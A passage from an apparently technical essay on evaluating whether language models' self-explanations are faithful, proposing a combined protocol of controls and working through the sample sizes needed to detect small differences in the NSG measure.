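Suppose the explanation mentions the inserted word in 60% of cases where the answer changed and 10% of cases where it didn't. If the answer changed in 100 of 1,000 cases, phi is 0.42. If it changed in 500, phi is 0.52, although the explanations distinguish the two kinds of case equally well. The correlation therefore depends on how often the insertions change the answer. The paper's second new measure, F-AUROC, removes this dependence and also accounts for how well a model can explain itself at different levels of detail.

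These tests avoid errors caused by a predictor's limited knowledge, misreadings and tendency to expect change. But an explanation can mention a word and still misdescribe its effect, such as by treating high blood pressure as reassuring. Long explanations also mention more words, whether or not those words mattered. Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural questions.

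The two approaches also give different results on model size. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on every measure. Mayne and colleagues found such a trend in the Qwen 3 family and to some extent in Gemma 3, but not among commercial models. The results may differ because of the choice of models or questions, or because the first approach measures whether an explanation mentions a factor and the second measures whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour. Running both on the same explanations would help narrow this down. Agreement between them on which models are more faithful would be better evidence than agreement among several predictors, which can share the same biases.

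### A combined protocol

The controls in the table work best together because each addresses a different error. They are ordered by what they apply to: first the predictor, then the baseline, the text of the explanation, and the reference model. An "inference" is a step that follows from the arguments here but has not been tested in this form by any of the studies.

| Step | Error it addresses | Status |
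|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the predictor on explanations known to be true or false | The predictor can't tell good explanations from bad ones | Published by Mills and colleagues (true) and Chen and colleagues (false); partly true explanations are an inference |
| 2. Use several predictors of rising strength and report each separately | The score reflects one predictor's weaknesses | Published by Mayne and colleagues, though with unequal samples |
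| 3. Compare with a rule that always predicts no change | The explanation gets credit for making the predictor cautious | Inference |
| 4. Add examples of the reference model's other answers to both conditions | The explanation gets credit for habits that a few answers would reveal | Published by Mills and colleagues |
| 5. Replace the explanation with irrelevant text of equal length | Extra text changes predictions whatever it says | Inference |
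| 6. Check whether the explanation gives away the answer | The predictor copies an answer without learning the reasons | Published for the original answer; applying it to the counterfactual is an inference |
| 7. Swap in another model's explanation | Any competent explanation would help as much | Published by Mayne and colleagues; using identical predictors for both explanations is an inference |
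| 8. Sample the reference model's answers repeatedly | The explanation gets the blame for the model's randomness | Published by Mayne and colleagues; limiting the test to stable answers is an inference |

Every condition should use the same pairs of questions and the same predictors. Otherwise a difference between two conditions may come from easier questions or a better predictor, as may have happened in the published comparison of predictor strength.

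The irrelevant text in step 5 needs to be as long as the explanation. For the heart patient, it could be a passage about the history of the stethoscope. If adding this text makes the predictor predict fewer changes, part of the gain from real explanations may come from their length rather than their content. If adding it lowers the predictor's accuracy, the gain may understate how much information the explanations contain, because their length also makes prediction harder.

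A passage about stethoscopes doesn't argue for an answer, so it can't be used to test whether a confident argument has an effect of its own. To test that, the evaluator could use the reference model's explanation for a different patient who received the same answer. This text has the right tone and format, but it may also correctly describe a rule that the model applies to all patients, so it isn't a neutral control. If it helps the predictor as much as the first patient's own explanation does, the gain doesn't depend on anything specific to that patient.

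The leakage check in step 6 can use a separate predictor that sees the explanation and the counterfactual, but not the original question or answer. It must quote any sentence that states what the reference model would do in the changed case. The evaluator then reports the pairs with quoted sentences separately, because removing them would also discard cases where the model correctly forecast its own behaviour.

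### How many pairs a comparison needs

Small differences in NSG are very small differences in accuracy. If the predictor is right 72% of the time without explanations, its error rate is 28%, and a 3-point difference in NSG is 3% of that:

0.03 × 0.28 = 0.0084, or 0.84 percentage points of accuracy

This is about the size of the advantage that self-explanations had over swapped ones. To detect it, the evaluator should give the predictor both explanations for each pair of questions. Pairs where both predictions are right or both are wrong don't help to separate the two explanations. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how often only one prediction is right:

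n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d²

D is the share of pairs on which only one of the two predictions is right, and d is the difference in accuracy. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. (This 0.84 is unrelated to the 0.84 points of accuracy.) If D is 10%, n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0084², or about 11,100 independent pairs. Only one prediction would be right on about 1,110 of them, with roughly 600 favouring one explanation and 510 the other.

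The same formula gives the first four rows of this table. The last row uses the standard formula for two separate samples, with accuracies of about 80% and 81%.

| Comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 3-point NSG difference, D = 5% | 5,600 |
| 3-point NSG difference, D = 10% | 11,100 |
| 3-point NSG difference, D = 20% | 22,200 |
| 1.7-point NSG difference (the uplift for Gemma 3), D = 10% | 34,600 |
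| 3-point NSG difference, different pairs for each explanation | 34,500 per explanation |

These are inferences from standard statistics, and the 10% is an assumption. A pilot study can measure the true share, but a small one gives only a rough estimate. If 30 of 300 pilot pairs separate the explanations, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, and the full study would need about 7,000 to 15,000 pairs.

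Showing that explanations help at all takes far fewer pairs. If they raise accuracy by 9 points and only one of the two predictions is right on 25% of pairs, about 240 pairs are enough. A study can therefore be large enough to show that explanations help but much too small to show that they help more than swapped explanations do.

Reporting each predictor separately requires more pairs, because testing five predictors gives five chances of a false positive. The simplest correction is to test each at the 1% level. Each predictor then needs about 16,500 pairs to detect the 3-point difference.

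Combining the five predictors provides less than five times as much evidence as using one, because they all read the same explanations and try to predict the same answers. If the correlation between any two predictors' results on the same pair is 0.5, five predictors on 7,000 pairs provide about as much information as 11,700 independent predictions, not 35,000.

Adding more pairs also doesn't remove differences caused by the wording of the prompt. Mayne and colleagues tested three versions of the prompt for Qwen3-32B on three datasets, changing only the role the model was told to play, such as "physician" or "cardiologist". NSG was 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%. They found no significant effect, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the wording could still shift NSG by as much as the 3-point difference in question. To detect a difference that small, an evaluator would have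 to repeat the comparison with several prompts and check that its direction holds.
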